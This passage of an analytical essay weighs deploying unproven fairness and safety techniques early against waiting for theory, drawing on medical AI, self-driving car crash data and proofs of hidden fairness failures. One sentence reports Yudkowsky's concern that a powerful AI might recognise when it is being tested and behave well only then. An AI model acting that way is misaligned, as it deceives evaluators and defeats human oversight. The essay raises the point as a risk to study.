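Rahimi and several colleagues proposed more such checks in 2018. According to *Google AI Expert*, a news article about their work, they suggested removing the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works, and running basic "sanity tests" on its results. A developer can run these checks on a fairness technique without any theorem. If the benefits office thinks that giving extra weight to certain past cases narrows the gap between groups, it can assign the same weights to cases at random and see whether the gap still shrinks. If it does, the choice of cases was not what narrowed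 the gap.

In a reply on Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak argued that when the aim is to understand something, it makes sense to start with what can already be analyzed and expand from there. He agreed with LeCun that practical work shouldn't wait for that understanding. But when batch normalization fails, an engineer loses some time, whereas a fairness or safety technique that fails can harm people who have never heard of it. It is therefore much easier to decide whether to study an unexplained technique than whether to use it on the public.

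### Reasons to deploy early

The systems that fairness and safety techniques change usually have no established theory either. The benefits office has no proof that its current model is fair, and it already knows that the model flags one group far more often. If the office waits for a proof before it reweights the training data, it keeps using that model in the meantime, so requiring proof only for changes favours whichever model it installed first.

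The argument that an unproven fix is "better than nothing" only works if the system would run anyway. Suppose a company releases a chatbot only because it has a filter that blocks dangerous answers. The fair comparison is then between a filtered chatbot and no chatbot. People who make this argument should therefore specify what would happen without the fix. Even when a system is already in use, staff may have learned to work around its flaws, and a change can introduce new ones that nobody is looking for yet.

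LeCun's point that theory follows invention supports deploying early. Researchers need working systems to study, so if everyone waits for the theory, it may never come. However, researchers can often study a technique without using it on the public. The MIT experiment on batch normalization took place in a laboratory, and the Franklin Institute burst its boilers in a quarry instead of on passenger boats. Public use is necessary mainly for studying failures that depend on how people respond to a deployed system, such as attackers sharing tricks or caseworkers starting to ignore a model's warnings.

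The philosopher Alex John London argues that a careful trial can justify using something that nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and it is still unclear why lithium stabilises moods. London also thinks that relying on plausible explanations has often hurt patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, on the theory that cutting out as much tissue as possible would keep the cancer from coming back. A series of clinical trials showed that this was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and had to stop early because more of them were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group.

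London concludes that developers should have to show that medical AI is accurate, and that a general preference for simpler models, even when they are less accurate, would lead to deaths. Instead, he wants strict limits on use. He says developers should state the system's exact task, test it on data from different settings, and compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure outcomes patients care about. Hospitals should then keep checking its accuracy as medicine changes.

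The standard counterexample is a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, so fewer of them died. If a hospital had used these ratings to decide whom to send home, some patients with asthma could have died. London replies that the network was right about who dies under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision without testing it on that decision.

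I think this reply is correct but undervalues explanation. The researchers found the problem because a simpler model, trained on the same data, had learned a rule about asthma that they could read. Reading a rule takes much less effort than running a trial, and no patient has to die first. An explanation cannot replace London's trials, since it may be wrong, but it can reveal some failures earlier. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of this debate, also takes a middle position, finding a compelling case against unexplained systems that act on their own but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

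London's argument is weaker for most fairness and safety techniques than for drugs, because developers rarely test them in trials like the ones he describes. Trial results may also go out of date sooner than they do for drugs, because a company may replace its chatbot within months and attackers change their methods once the old ones stop working, whereas patients' bodies change little from year to year.

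### Reasons to wait

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain uses the term "intellectual debt" for what people take on when they find out that something works but not why. Such debt can be worth having. Zittrain says that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knows how it works, and he sees no reason to worry about a program that invents pizza recipes. He does worry about what happens when many unexplained successes pile up.

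People who don't know why something works cannot predict when it will stop working. Students at MIT changed a photo of a cat in ways that no person would notice, and Google's image recognition system classified it as guacamole. The system's high accuracy on ordinary photos had not shown that it could fail this way.

Unexplained systems can also interact. Zittrain describes two Amazon booksellers whose programs set prices for the same book. Every day, one program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.27059 times the first's. Multiplying these numbers gives 1.268, so both prices rose by about 27% a day, until the cheaper copy cost over $1.7 million. Each rule made sense by itself. A chatbot with ten safety techniques has 45 pairs that might interfere with each other, and over a thousand combinations of two or more. Developers can't test all of these in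 every situation, and a theory could help them identify which ones to worry about.

Finally, Zittrain fears that the missing explanations will never be found. Companies have most of the data, and they may be satisfied with answers that work. If public funding and academic prestige also go to such answers, fewer people will look for explanations. LeCun expects the opposite, that useful techniques will attract theorists. Both happen. Steamboat explosions led to the Franklin Institute's funding, but only after decades of deaths. Zittrain proposes that society keep a kind of balance sheet of where it relies on unexplained answers, to show what needs explaining.

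Another objection to early deployment is that it amounts to an experiment on people who did not consent. In 2018 the computer scientist and statistician Michael Jordan compared large automated decision systems to bridges and buildings built before civil engineering existed. Some of these collapsed and killed people, most of whom had not known they were testing a design.

Jordan gave an example from his wife's pregnancy, when an ultrasound showed white spots around the heart of the fetus. A geneticist told them that the spots were markers for Down syndrome and that the risk was now 1 in 20. A further test could settle the question, but it had a roughly 1 in 300 chance of killing the fetus. Jordan looked up the evidence and found that it came from a British study done ten years earlier on a lower-resolution machine. He suspected that the spots in the new image were just noise. When he told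 the geneticist, she said that this explained why such diagnoses had increased a few years before, when the new machine arrived. This distribution shift harmed expectant parents. Jordan and his wife declined the test and had a healthy baby, but he believes that other parents accepted it and that some healthy fetuses died.

Supporters of early deployment can reply that nobody agreed to the existing system either. If the benefits office investigates an honest applicant because it was slow to fix its model, that applicant is also harmed by a decision other people made. I find this reply convincing but incomplete, because deploying early and waiting often harm different people. Suppose reweighting spares 100 honest applicants in one group a fraud check and subjects 60 honest applicants in the other group to one. The total falls by 40, but the 60 would not have been checked under the old model.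 Researchers running a drug trial deal with this problem by asking participants for consent, which the benefits office could hardly do.

A weak fix can also make people less careful. If a filter blocks 80% of a chatbot's dangerous answers, and the company trusts it enough to open the chatbot to ten times as many users, twice as many dangerous answers will get through as before. A fix can also displace a better remedy. Once the gap between groups has shrunk on its test set, the benefits office may cancel plans to have a person review each flag. The usual reply is that the office should describe the fix honestly and keep the review. That would solve the problem, but the office has an incentive to do neither, because reviewers cost money and a good test result seems to justify doing without them.

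The most extreme argument for waiting is that a failure could leave nobody able to try again. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, argued in 2022 that people normally solve hard engineering problems by learning from failures. With an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, he wrote, they have to succeed on the "first critical try". They can practise on weaker systems, but he expects many techniques that work on those to fail on a stronger one. For example, a stronger system might recognise when people are testing it and behave well only then.

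AI companies have mostly argued for deploying early. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it could not predict in a laboratory all the ways people would use or abuse its systems, so it had to learn from real use. Anthropic argued the same year that researchers need access to the most capable models because some safety problems may not appear in weaker ones. Both companies make money by releasing models, which is a reason for some scepticism about the conclusion but doesn't make the argument wrong.

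The choice between deploying early and waiting depends mainly on whether small failures come before large ones and resemble them. If they do, each release teaches developers something they will need later; otherwise, a series of successful releases mostly makes developers more confident. This is hard to find out in advance because the evidence comes from systems that are not yet dangerous enough to settle the question.

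Yudkowsky's argument is a reason not to build a very powerful system that will be safe only if an unproven technique works, but it gives little reason to leave that technique off a chatbot that millions of people already use.

### A model of the choice

A small calculation can show when early use pays. It compares using a technique now with waiting until its theory arrives, and uses six quantities:

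- $p$, the probability that the technique works
- $b$, the benefit per month if it works
- $h$, the harm per month if it doesn't, which continues until somebody detects the failure and stops using it
- $d$, the rate per month at which people detect a failure
- $R$, the lasting loss from a failure, which stopping does not undo
- $T$, the number of months until the theory arrives and settles whether the technique works

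Benefit and harm are relative to what happens without the technique. If the technique works, using it early gains $b$ a month for $T$ months, or $bT$ in total. If it fails, the probability that nobody has noticed after $t$ months is $e^{-dt}$. Adding this up over the whole period gives the expected number of months of undetected harm:

$$\int_0^T e^{-dt}\,dt = \frac{1-e^{-dT}}{d}$$

Early use therefore pays on average if

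$$p\,b\,T > (1-p)\left[h\,\frac{1-e^{-dT}}{d} + R\right]$$

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A technique has a 70% chance of working. It does 10 units of good a month if it works and 60 units of harm if it doesn't, and its theory is three years away, so $p=0.7$, $b=10$, $h=60$ and $T=36$. The left-hand side is then 252. The table gives the expected result of early use for four detection rates, first with no lasting loss and then with a lasting loss of 600 units.

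| Detection rate $d$ | Expected months of undetected harm | Result if $R=0$ | Result if $R=600$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.0 | +162 | −18 |
| 0.1 | 9.7 | +77 | −103 |
| 0.05 | 16.7 | −48 | −228 |
| 0.01 | 30.2 | −292 | −472 |

With no lasting loss, early use breaks even at $252/(0.3 \times 60) = 14$ months of expected undetected harm, which corresponds to a detection rate of about 0.064. So whether a technique with a given chance of working is worth deploying early can depend on how soon people would notice that it had failed.

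Better detection also reduces how sure one needs to be that the technique works. With no lasting loss, early use is better than waiting only if $p$ is above 83% when $d=0.01$, but 45% is enough when $d=0.2$. A 70% chance may well be too optimistic for a technique that has only passed tests, given that London cites a failure rate of about half for drugs that reach the last stage of clinical trials. At $p=0.5$, early use would still be better with fast detection, but only by 30 units.

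In this example, early use is better only if $T$ is long enough, even though a short $T$ leaves less time for things to go wrong. Early use loses an average of 11 units a month at first ($0.3 \times 60 - 0.7 \times 10$) and makes up for this only later, once people have probably caught a failure. With $d=0.2$, waiting is better if the theory is less than about a year away. With $d=0.01$, early use is better only if the theory is more than 19 years away. If LeCun is right that simple theorems about neural networks may not exist, $T$ could be very long, which favours early use as long as $R$ is small.

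Most of the arguments above concern one of these quantities. London's trials would make failures more likely to be found before general use, which would raise $p$ for the techniques that pass. Intellectual debt lowers $d$, because it is hard to trace a failure to one of many techniques that nobody understands. False assurance also lowers $d$, because people who trust a fix stop checking it. Yudkowsky argues that $R$ is enormous for some systems. If $R$ were a million units, early use would be worse than waiting even if the technique were 99% likely to work, and detection would hardly matter.

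The model adds everyone's benefits and harms together, so it can't address Jordan's complaint that some people are harmed for other people's gain. It treats a technique as either working or failing, though many work for some groups and not for others. It assumes that a false alarm never ends the use of a good technique, and that early use doesn't affect when the theory arrives. LeCun and Zittrain disagree about this last assumption. The model also allows only full use now or none until $T$. Trying the technique on a tenth of cases would reduce $b$ and $h$ to a tenth, but might still reveal a failure fairly quickly.

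The least realistic assumption is probably that $d$ is known and constant. Developers can estimate the benefit of a technique from tests, but they can hardly estimate how quickly they would notice a kind of failure they haven't thought of. If anything, I expect them to overestimate their speed. Failures that are easy to notice tend to be found early, so after months without an alarm, any remaining failure may be one that is hard to notice.

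### Self-driving cars

The best-known estimate of the harm caused by waiting is about self-driving cars. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute, modelled 500 possible futures. In each, they compared allowing sales once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver with allowing sales only once the cars are nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes one of these comparisons in detail.

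In one scenario, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020 and become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, because they learn from the miles they drive. They account for 80% of all miles after 40 years and save 1.1 million lives in the United States by 2070. If regulators hold the cars back until they are almost perfect, they go on sale in 2040. Buyers then adopt them faster, and they reach 80% of miles in 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070, about 520,000 fewer. In the other scenarios the difference was often smaller, but waiting never saved more lives in the long run.

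In the terms of the model above, Kalra and Groves set $p$ to 1. They assume that the cars are safer than human drivers from the first day and keep improving. Their estimate therefore measures the harm from delaying a car that everyone knows to be safer, and in 2017 nobody knew this about any car. They acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car has reached a given level of safety. Kalra also warned that a backlash after one bad crash could stop the whole industry, and guessed that the right time for release is somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was president of a self-driving car company, and states that he had no influence on the work.

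Waymo, a sister company of Google, has reported some evidence on whether driverless cars are safer. It has run taxis without a driver since 2020, and it compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, using police records and adjusting for the areas where its cars drive most. Through December 2025, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. By June 2026, when its cars had driven 271 million miles, it put that reduction at 95% and the reduction in crashes with any injury at 82%.

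Waymo's cars had 3 serious crashes over that distance, and the 95% figure implies that human drivers would have had about 58. Because 3 is such a small count, Waymo's long-run average over the same distance could plausibly be as high as 9, which would still be about 85% below the human figure. Chance is therefore a smaller concern than the possibility that the human figure is wrong or that crashes are counted differently for the two groups.

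Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied the reports that US operators must file about crashes of automated cars. About half of the driverless cars that crashed had no passenger, so there was nobody inside to injure. Among crashes above a fixed level of severity, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. When Jang counted only the driverless cars with a passenger, the share rose to 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap. These figures measure how often a crash injures someone once it happens, so they don't show that Waymo's cars crash more often than the company reports. Empty cars also can't explain the 93% drop that Waymo reports in crashes that injure pedestrians, since a pedestrian is just as exposed to an empty car.

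Results that do not rely on Waymo's own comparison are mostly consistent with it. Jang cites a 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, that found a 68% lower rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. The reductions were only slightly smaller compared with new cars that have modern driver assistance. Waymo employees helped do the analysis, but Waymo has little control over the number of claims because they come from people seeking money from the company.

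These figures don't establish how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers on deaths, which is what Kalra and Groves were counting. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, Waymo's cars would have to drive about 270 million miles without any death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. Waymo has only just driven this far, and its cars have been in fatal crashes, including some that other drivers caused. Serious injuries are a good surrogate for deaths, but they don't measure deaths directly.

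Selection is also a problem, because few operators publish how many miles they drive. Researchers can therefore calculate crash rates for Waymo but not for most of its competitors. Cruise, once Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, lost its permit to run driverless cars in California in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis the following year. Kalra had feared roughly this kind of backlash, though it stopped only one company rather than the whole industry.

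The crash data suggest that a long ban on Waymo's cars would have caused many injuries, and that Kalra and Groves were right to count the harm of delay. But Waymo's deployment differed from their early scenario. It owned every car, started in a small part of the Phoenix area, added cities one at a time, and could take its whole fleet off the road if something went wrong. In the model's terms, this kept $h$ small and $d$ high while the company found out whether $p$ was as high as it hoped. The data are much weaker evidence for letting anyone buy a car that is 10% safer.

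### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a similar choice about general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain new abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to interpret. Policymakers who act early may lock in measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer serious harm.

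For Kalra and Groves, acting early meant letting self-driving cars onto the road, whereas in the evidence dilemma it means imposing safeguards on a technology that companies are already releasing. Someone who worries about unproven AI systems might therefore want to release them late but require safeguards early, even though the safeguards are also unproven. I don't think this is inconsistent. If a required filter turns out to be useless, a government can repeal the requirement, and the main losses are money, some harmless answers that were blocked, and whatever false confidence the filter created. But once a company has published a dangerous model for anyone to download, it may be impossible to take the model back.

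Still, a bad rule is hard to repeal, because companies build products around it, auditors earn their living by checking it, and officials dislike admitting that it never worked. The steamboat law of 1838 stayed in force for fourteen years with no significant effect on explosions.

The report's first edition, from January 2025, described two approaches that might ease the dilemma. In the first, a company or government decides in advance which new evidence of risk will trigger which safeguard, so that it can act without first debating what to do. This makes waiting less risky, provided that someone is looking for the evidence and that it appears before the harm does. In the second, developers have to show that a model is safe before they release it. The developer then bears the burden of delay while the evidence is missing, whereas now the public mostly bears the risk. But nobody can yet prove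 much about the overall behaviour of a large chatbot, so regulators would have to decide what weaker evidence to accept.

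## What do the usual tests of a fairness technique fail to show?

A regulator who cannot get a proof will probably have to accept a test result, such as a small gap between groups on one metric. Even if that result is accurate, the technique can have a hidden failure, one that its own tests and metrics do not show. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers described five kinds of hidden failure in techniques already in circulation, finding some through proofs and others through experiments.

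### Metrics that conflict

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, a program that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who were not charged with a new crime within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants as higher-risk, but only 23% of the white ones. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied, also correctly, that its ratings were about equally precise for both groups. Among defendants rated higher-risk, 63% of the Black ones and 59% of the white ones reoffended.

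Within months, Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that such conflicts are unavoidable. Chouldechova's version needs only a little algebra. Suppose the benefits office screens $N$ applicants from one group, and let $p$ be the base rate of fraud, $v$ the model's precision and $m$ its miss rate, the share of actual fraud that it fails to flag. The model then correctly flags $pN(1-m)$ people. Since a share $v$ of all flags is correct, there are $(1-v)/v$ wrong flags for every correct one. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of honest applicants, $(1-p)N$, gives

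$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot(1-m)$$

Suppose a fraud detector has a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.3 in both groups. Its false positive rate in each group is the ratio of fraudulent to honest applications, multiplied by (1 − precision)/precision and by (1 − miss rate). The last two factors multiply to about 0.47 in both groups. If half of the first group's applications are fraudulent, the ratio is 1 and the false positive rate is 47%. If 30% of the second group's applications are fraudulent, the ratio is 3/7 and the false positive rate is 20%. An honest applicant in the first group is therefore more than twice as likely to face a fraud check, and retraining cannot change this while precision and the miss rate stay the same.

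The office can choose which rate to leave unequal. If it wants a false positive rate of 20% and a precision of 0.6 in both groups, it has to miss 70% of the fraud in the first group instead of 30%. It can also try to build a better model. With a precision of 0.9 and a miss rate of 0.1 in both groups, the false positive rates would be 10% and about 4%, so the gap would shrink from 27 points to 6. But the gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or the model never flags an honest person. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for risk scores, and showed that even nearly satisfying all their conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions.

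ProPublica found the gap in COMPAS without a theorem, and a test that reported all three rates would reveal such a gap wherever base rates differ. But the office could not learn from testing alone that the gap is permanent. Its engineers could spend years trying one technique after another, taking each failure as a reason to try the next.

### Fair decisions that combine badly

Most fairness tests examine one decision, but people often face several. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) studied what happens when decisions that are each fair are combined. Their main definition of fairness, called individual fairness, requires that similar people have similar chances. For instance, if two applicants' qualifications differ by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, their chances of admission to a college may differ by at most 5 percentage points.

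Suppose two such applicants apply to the same ten colleges, and each college admits one of them with a probability of 10% and the other with a probability of 5%. Every college passes the test. But applicants mostly care about getting at least one offer, and if the colleges decide independently, the probability of that is

$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

The first applicant has about a 65% chance of getting in somewhere and the second about 40%, so the gap has grown from 5 points to 25. It would peak at 26 points with 13 colleges and fall below 5 again only with 58 or more, when both applicants are almost certain to get in.

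Real colleges all see the same grades, so their decisions are not independent. If every college made the same decision about an applicant, the gap would stay at 5 points, so the true gap is probably between 5 points and the figure for independent decisions. The problem also mostly affects selective decisions. Dwork and Ilvento proved that a fair system in which everyone has at least a 50% chance of an offer stays fair when another fair college is added, if that college also gives everyone at least a 50% chance of admission.

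A limit on the difference between two people's probabilities is easy to meet when both probabilities are low. A college could admit one applicant with a probability of 5%, never admit the other, and still pass. In *Multiplicative Metric Fairness Under Composition*, Mossé (2023) studied a definition that limits the ratio instead. If $d$ is the distance between two people's qualifications, neither may be more than $e^{d}$ times as likely as the other to be accepted. This definition has the same form as differential privacy, and it also combines predictably. For example, an applicant who is twice as likely as another to get into each college might be only 1.6 times as likely to get at least one offer. When a student needs two positive decisions, such as admission and financial aid, the ratios multiply, so someone who is twice as likely to get each is four times as likely to get both. The unfairness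 can still grow, but each office can calculate in advance how bad it could get.

Two decision rules that are fair separately can also be unfair together when they compete. Suppose a website has one space for an advert, and two equally qualified people visit it, one of them a new parent. An employer bids to show each of them a job advert 80% of the time. A shop selling household goods bids 75% of the time for the parent and 25% of the time for the other visitor, and it always outbids the employer. The parent then sees the job advert 20% of the time and the other visitor sees it 60% of the time. The employer treated them identically, and the shop had a reasonable basis for treating them differently. Dwork and Ilvento proved that such pairs of rules exist for nearly any two competing tasks, whichever way the website settles ties.

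They also found a simple remedy, in which the website picks one advertiser at random and only then checks whether that advertiser wants to bid. If it picks each advertiser half the time, both visitors see the job advert 40% of the time, but the website shows fewer adverts overall.

Even when two groups have exactly the same average on each score, a program that multiplies the scores can rank one group below the other. For example, a bookshop might score books from 1 to 4 for expected clicks and again for expected ratings, then rank them by the product. One book by a woman scores 1 for clicks and 4 for ratings, and another scores 4 and 1. Two books by men score 2 and 3, and 3 and 2. Women and men both average 2.5 on each score, but the product is 4 for each of the women's books and 6 for each of the men's, so the men's books get the top two places.

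A sequence of decisions can be unfair even if each step passes a fairness audit. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) describes a company that hires teams and later promotes the best performer on each. The company may hire fairly and compare the members of each team fairly, yet almost never promote minority employees because it nearly always puts them on a team with someone more qualified. It might do this to keep them from being promoted, or to give each of them a mentor.

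Testing the whole system would catch many of these failures without requiring a theorem. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, for example, found that an advert intended to be gender-neutral reached fewer women because other advertisers were paying more for women's attention. But a single college or advertiser can test only its own part, because the college does not know what the other nine decided and the advertiser does not see its competitors' bids. Dwork and Ilvento add that a failed test of one part is not conclusive either, because parts that look unfair can sometimes combine into a fair system.

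Even someone with all the data has to decide what to measure. Suppose the company has a 10% chance of hiring each of two similar candidates, but once hired, one has a 90% chance of promotion and the other has a 10% chance. Over the whole process, their chances of promotion are 9% and 1%. This 8-point gap would pass a 10-point limit, although the two, if hired, would probably feel they had received very different jobs. Dwork and colleagues therefore distinguish a candidate's chances before hiring from their chances once hired. A tester who had not thought of this could easily report the wrong figure.

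### Subgroups

In 2017 Michael Kearns, Seth Neel, Aaron Roth and Zhiwei Steven Wu pointed out that a model can treat men and women equally, and two racial groups equally, while treating some combinations of sex and race very differently. They called this "fairness gerrymandering". Here are the approval rates of a lender that has the same number of applicants from each combination of sex and race.

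| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial group A | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Racial group B | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both groups | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A lender can reject every man in racial group A and every woman in racial group B, yet an auditor who compares men with women, or one racial group with the other, may find no gap.

A fairness technique can push a system towards a result similar to this model's, even if nobody intends it. Dwork and Ilvento describe an employer who notices that fewer women than men see its job advert, and so bids more to show it to women. Suppose 40 of 100 qualified women are new mothers, and a household-goods advertiser always outbids the employer for them. At first the advert reaches 60 of 100 qualified men and 36 of the other 60 women. The employer raises its bids until the advert reaches all 60. It now reaches 60% of both men and women, so the employer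 has no reason to keep looking for a problem, although none of the 40 new mothers sees the advert.

An auditor who thinks to check the right group can find such failures by counting errors. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photo. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The test required a set of photos with enough people in each combination of skin tone and sex, but no theorem.

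But the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 20 groups when taken one at a time and 1,024 when all ten are combined. Under the inequality used to calculate the benefits office's margins, we would need about 530 people in each of the 1,024 groups, or over half a million in total, to have 95% confidence that every estimated rate is within 10 percentage points of the true one. Rare combinations may not have 530 members. Kearns and colleagues also proved that even with enough data, finding the worst-treated subgroup is as hard as a learning problem with no known efficient solution in the worst case, though ordinary learning programs often do well on that problem in practice.

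More data cannot help if the attribute is missing from it. For example, an employer may be forbidden to ask whether applicants have children, while the household-goods advertiser is free to target parents. Dwork and Ilvento point out that techniques designed to protect very many overlapping groups at once, such as multicalibration, also fail in this case, because they can only protect groups that the data describes. Theory is useful here mainly because it shows why the employer should find out which groups other advertisers are competing for.

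### Effects that arrive later

Lydia Liu, Sarah Dean, Esther Rolf, Max Simchowitz and Moritz Hardt (2018) asked what happens to borrowers after a bank adopts a fairness rule. Their model assumes that a borrower's credit score rises after they repay a loan and falls by more after they default. Suppose it rises by 75 points or falls by 150. A borrower who repays with probability $q$ can expect a change of

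$$75q - 150(1-q)$$

This is positive if $q$ is above 67%. If the bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, it makes money only if $q$ is above 80%. Borrowers between 67% and 80% would benefit from loans that the bank has no reason to give them, so lending more can help a group. But lending to people below 67% lowers their scores on average.

Suppose that in a group of 100 applicants, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance, 20 have a 50% chance and 40 have a 30% chance. The bank approves the applicants most likely to repay first. The last column shows the expected change averaged over all 100 applicants.

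| Share approved | Lowest repayment probability approved | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 |
| 40% | 70% | +12.0 |
| 60% | 50% | +4.5 |
| 80% | 30% | −12.0 |

A bank that cares only about profit might approve loans for 20% of one group and 80% of a much larger one. If it must then approve the same share of both, the most profitable way to comply is to raise the smaller group's approval rate to nearly 80%. That group's average credit score then falls by about 12 points, and its members will find it harder to borrow next time. If the shared rate were 40%, the same rule would help them. At 60% they would still gain, but less than if the bank had only pursued profit.

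Liu and colleagues also ran a simulation with real US credit scores. Requiring equal approval rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers when a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, but not when it cost ten times as much. At ten times, the bank also approved fewer white borrowers, so the rate it had to match was lower. The same fairness rule can therefore harm or help borrowers depending on the bank's profit margin, which no fairness metric includes.

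The bank could find this failure without theory by following the new borrowers for a few years. It could hardly find it in its existing records, because it used to reject such people and so has no data on their repayments. A small trial would supply that data before most of the harm occurred. The theory provides a reason to run the trial and to measure how the chance of repayment declines as approvals expand.

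The model used by Liu and colleagues follows borrowers through one loan and counts only their credit scores, so it ignores what they did with the money. A family that defaults after five years in a better home may not regret the loan. But approval rates are a surrogate measure, and Liu and colleagues showed that improving them can lower the credit scores that lenders will later use to judge these borrowers.

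### Bias that leaves the metric but stays in the model

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words people use in similar contexts have similar lists. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that embeddings trained on news articles placed "programmer" closer to "man" and "homemaker" closer to "woman". They proposed a simple correction. First find the direction in the space of numbers that separates words such as "he" and "she", and call it $g$, with length 1. Then remove that direction from every word $w$ that should be neutral:

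$$w' = w - (w\cdot g)\,g$$

The usual measure of a word's bias was how far it lay along $g$. The correction makes this exactly zero for every neutral word, whatever else the embedding contains.

In 2019 Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed that much of the bias remained after the correction. A toy example with two numbers per word shows why. Suppose the first number is the word's position along $g$, and "nurse" is (−0.6, 0.8), "receptionist" is (−0.5, 0.9), "captain" is (0.6, −0.8) and "boss" is (0.5, −0.9). The correction sets every first number to zero. But "nurse" and "receptionist" still have large positive second numbers, and "captain" and "boss" have large negative ones, so the second number still separates the two pairs.

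Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words most strongly associated with men and the 500 most strongly associated with women in the original embedding. After the correction, a standard program that was given no information about gender sorted all 1,000 into two clusters. The clusters matched the original associations for 92.5% of the words. The old metric could not have detected this, because it measured only the direction that the correction had deleted.

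This discovery came from better testing and involved no theorem. Clustering words takes minutes, but about three years passed before Gonen and Goldberg published this check. In the meantime, other researchers used and extended the correction.

Developers still use the same formula on much larger models. In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) tested it on language models that recommend films and books. They gave each model pairs of requests that had the same viewing history and differed only in whether the user was a woman or a man. They then measured the output shift and the internal shift. The output shift is the difference between the two lists of ten recommendations, with more weight on the top places. It ranges from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common. The internal shift is how much the model's internal numbers change between the two requests.

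To reduce the internal shift, Lu and colleagues used activation steering, removing the average difference between "woman" and "man" requests from the five layers where it was largest. In Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, this cut the internal shift in film recommendations 7.8-fold. But the output shift rose 113%, from 0.359 to 0.764, meaning that the films recommended to women and men with identical histories differed much more than before. A smaller Qwen model showed the same pattern, with the output shift rising by 25% for films and 54% for books.

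In the word embeddings, the bias disappeared from the metric but remained elsewhere in the model. Here the internal metric improved while the outcome that users would notice got worse. Comparing the recommendations before and after would have exposed this, so only a developer who judged the technique by the model's internal numbers would have missed it. Without a theory of how those numbers produce recommendations, a developer cannot predict the result of changing them. Lu and colleagues suggest that the removal destabilised the model instead of making it neutral. One could check this by removing a random direction of the same size. If the lists diverged just as much, the damage would have little to do with gender.

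Lu and colleagues also found the opposite mismatch. For some users, the recommendations barely changed with the stated gender although the internal numbers changed a lot. A test of outputs alone cannot detect this. The evidence that this mismatch matters is weaker. When they split the users of one model at the median of each measure, 23.4% had a small output shift and a large internal one, close to the 25% expected if the two measures were unrelated. The internal measure also depends heavily on which words it covers. For the same model and the gender cue, it was over 800 times larger when they used only the words that stated the user's gender than when they averaged over the whole request. So a large internal shift may be an early sign of unfair behaviour, or it may just mean that the internal numbers encode the word "woman".

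### Is evaluation the real problem?

Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) argue in *Position* that fairness failures in generative models, which produce text or images, are ultimately an evaluation problem. They say developers have plenty of techniques, but nobody can tell which ones work because each study measures fairness differently and omits details that affect the result.

They support this with a test of one small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model wrote 3,200 texts about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations, and a program counted how many texts contained stereotyped keywords. The table gives the highest rate among the four groups.

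| What the model had to write | Highest rate of stereotyped keywords |
|---|---|
| Description of a job applicant | 6.5% |
| Continuation of a story | 23% |
| Notes on a workplace incident | 13% |
| Personnel memo | 4% |

An auditor who rejects any model above 5% would approve this one after testing memos and reject it after testing stories. Chance also affects the result. When Vladimirova and colleagues repeated a fixed set of requests with five random seeds, the highest rate ranged from 9.4% to 12.5%. The groups looked nearly the same when the results were averaged over all four kinds of text.

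The experiment is good evidence that testing one prompt format is not enough. *Safety Under Scaffolding* also found differences between formats in safety tests. The experiment is weaker evidence that the verdicts contradict each other. A story describes its characters and a memo mostly does not, so the model may really stereotype more in stories. Both results could then be correct, and a company generating memos would need a different test from one generating stories.

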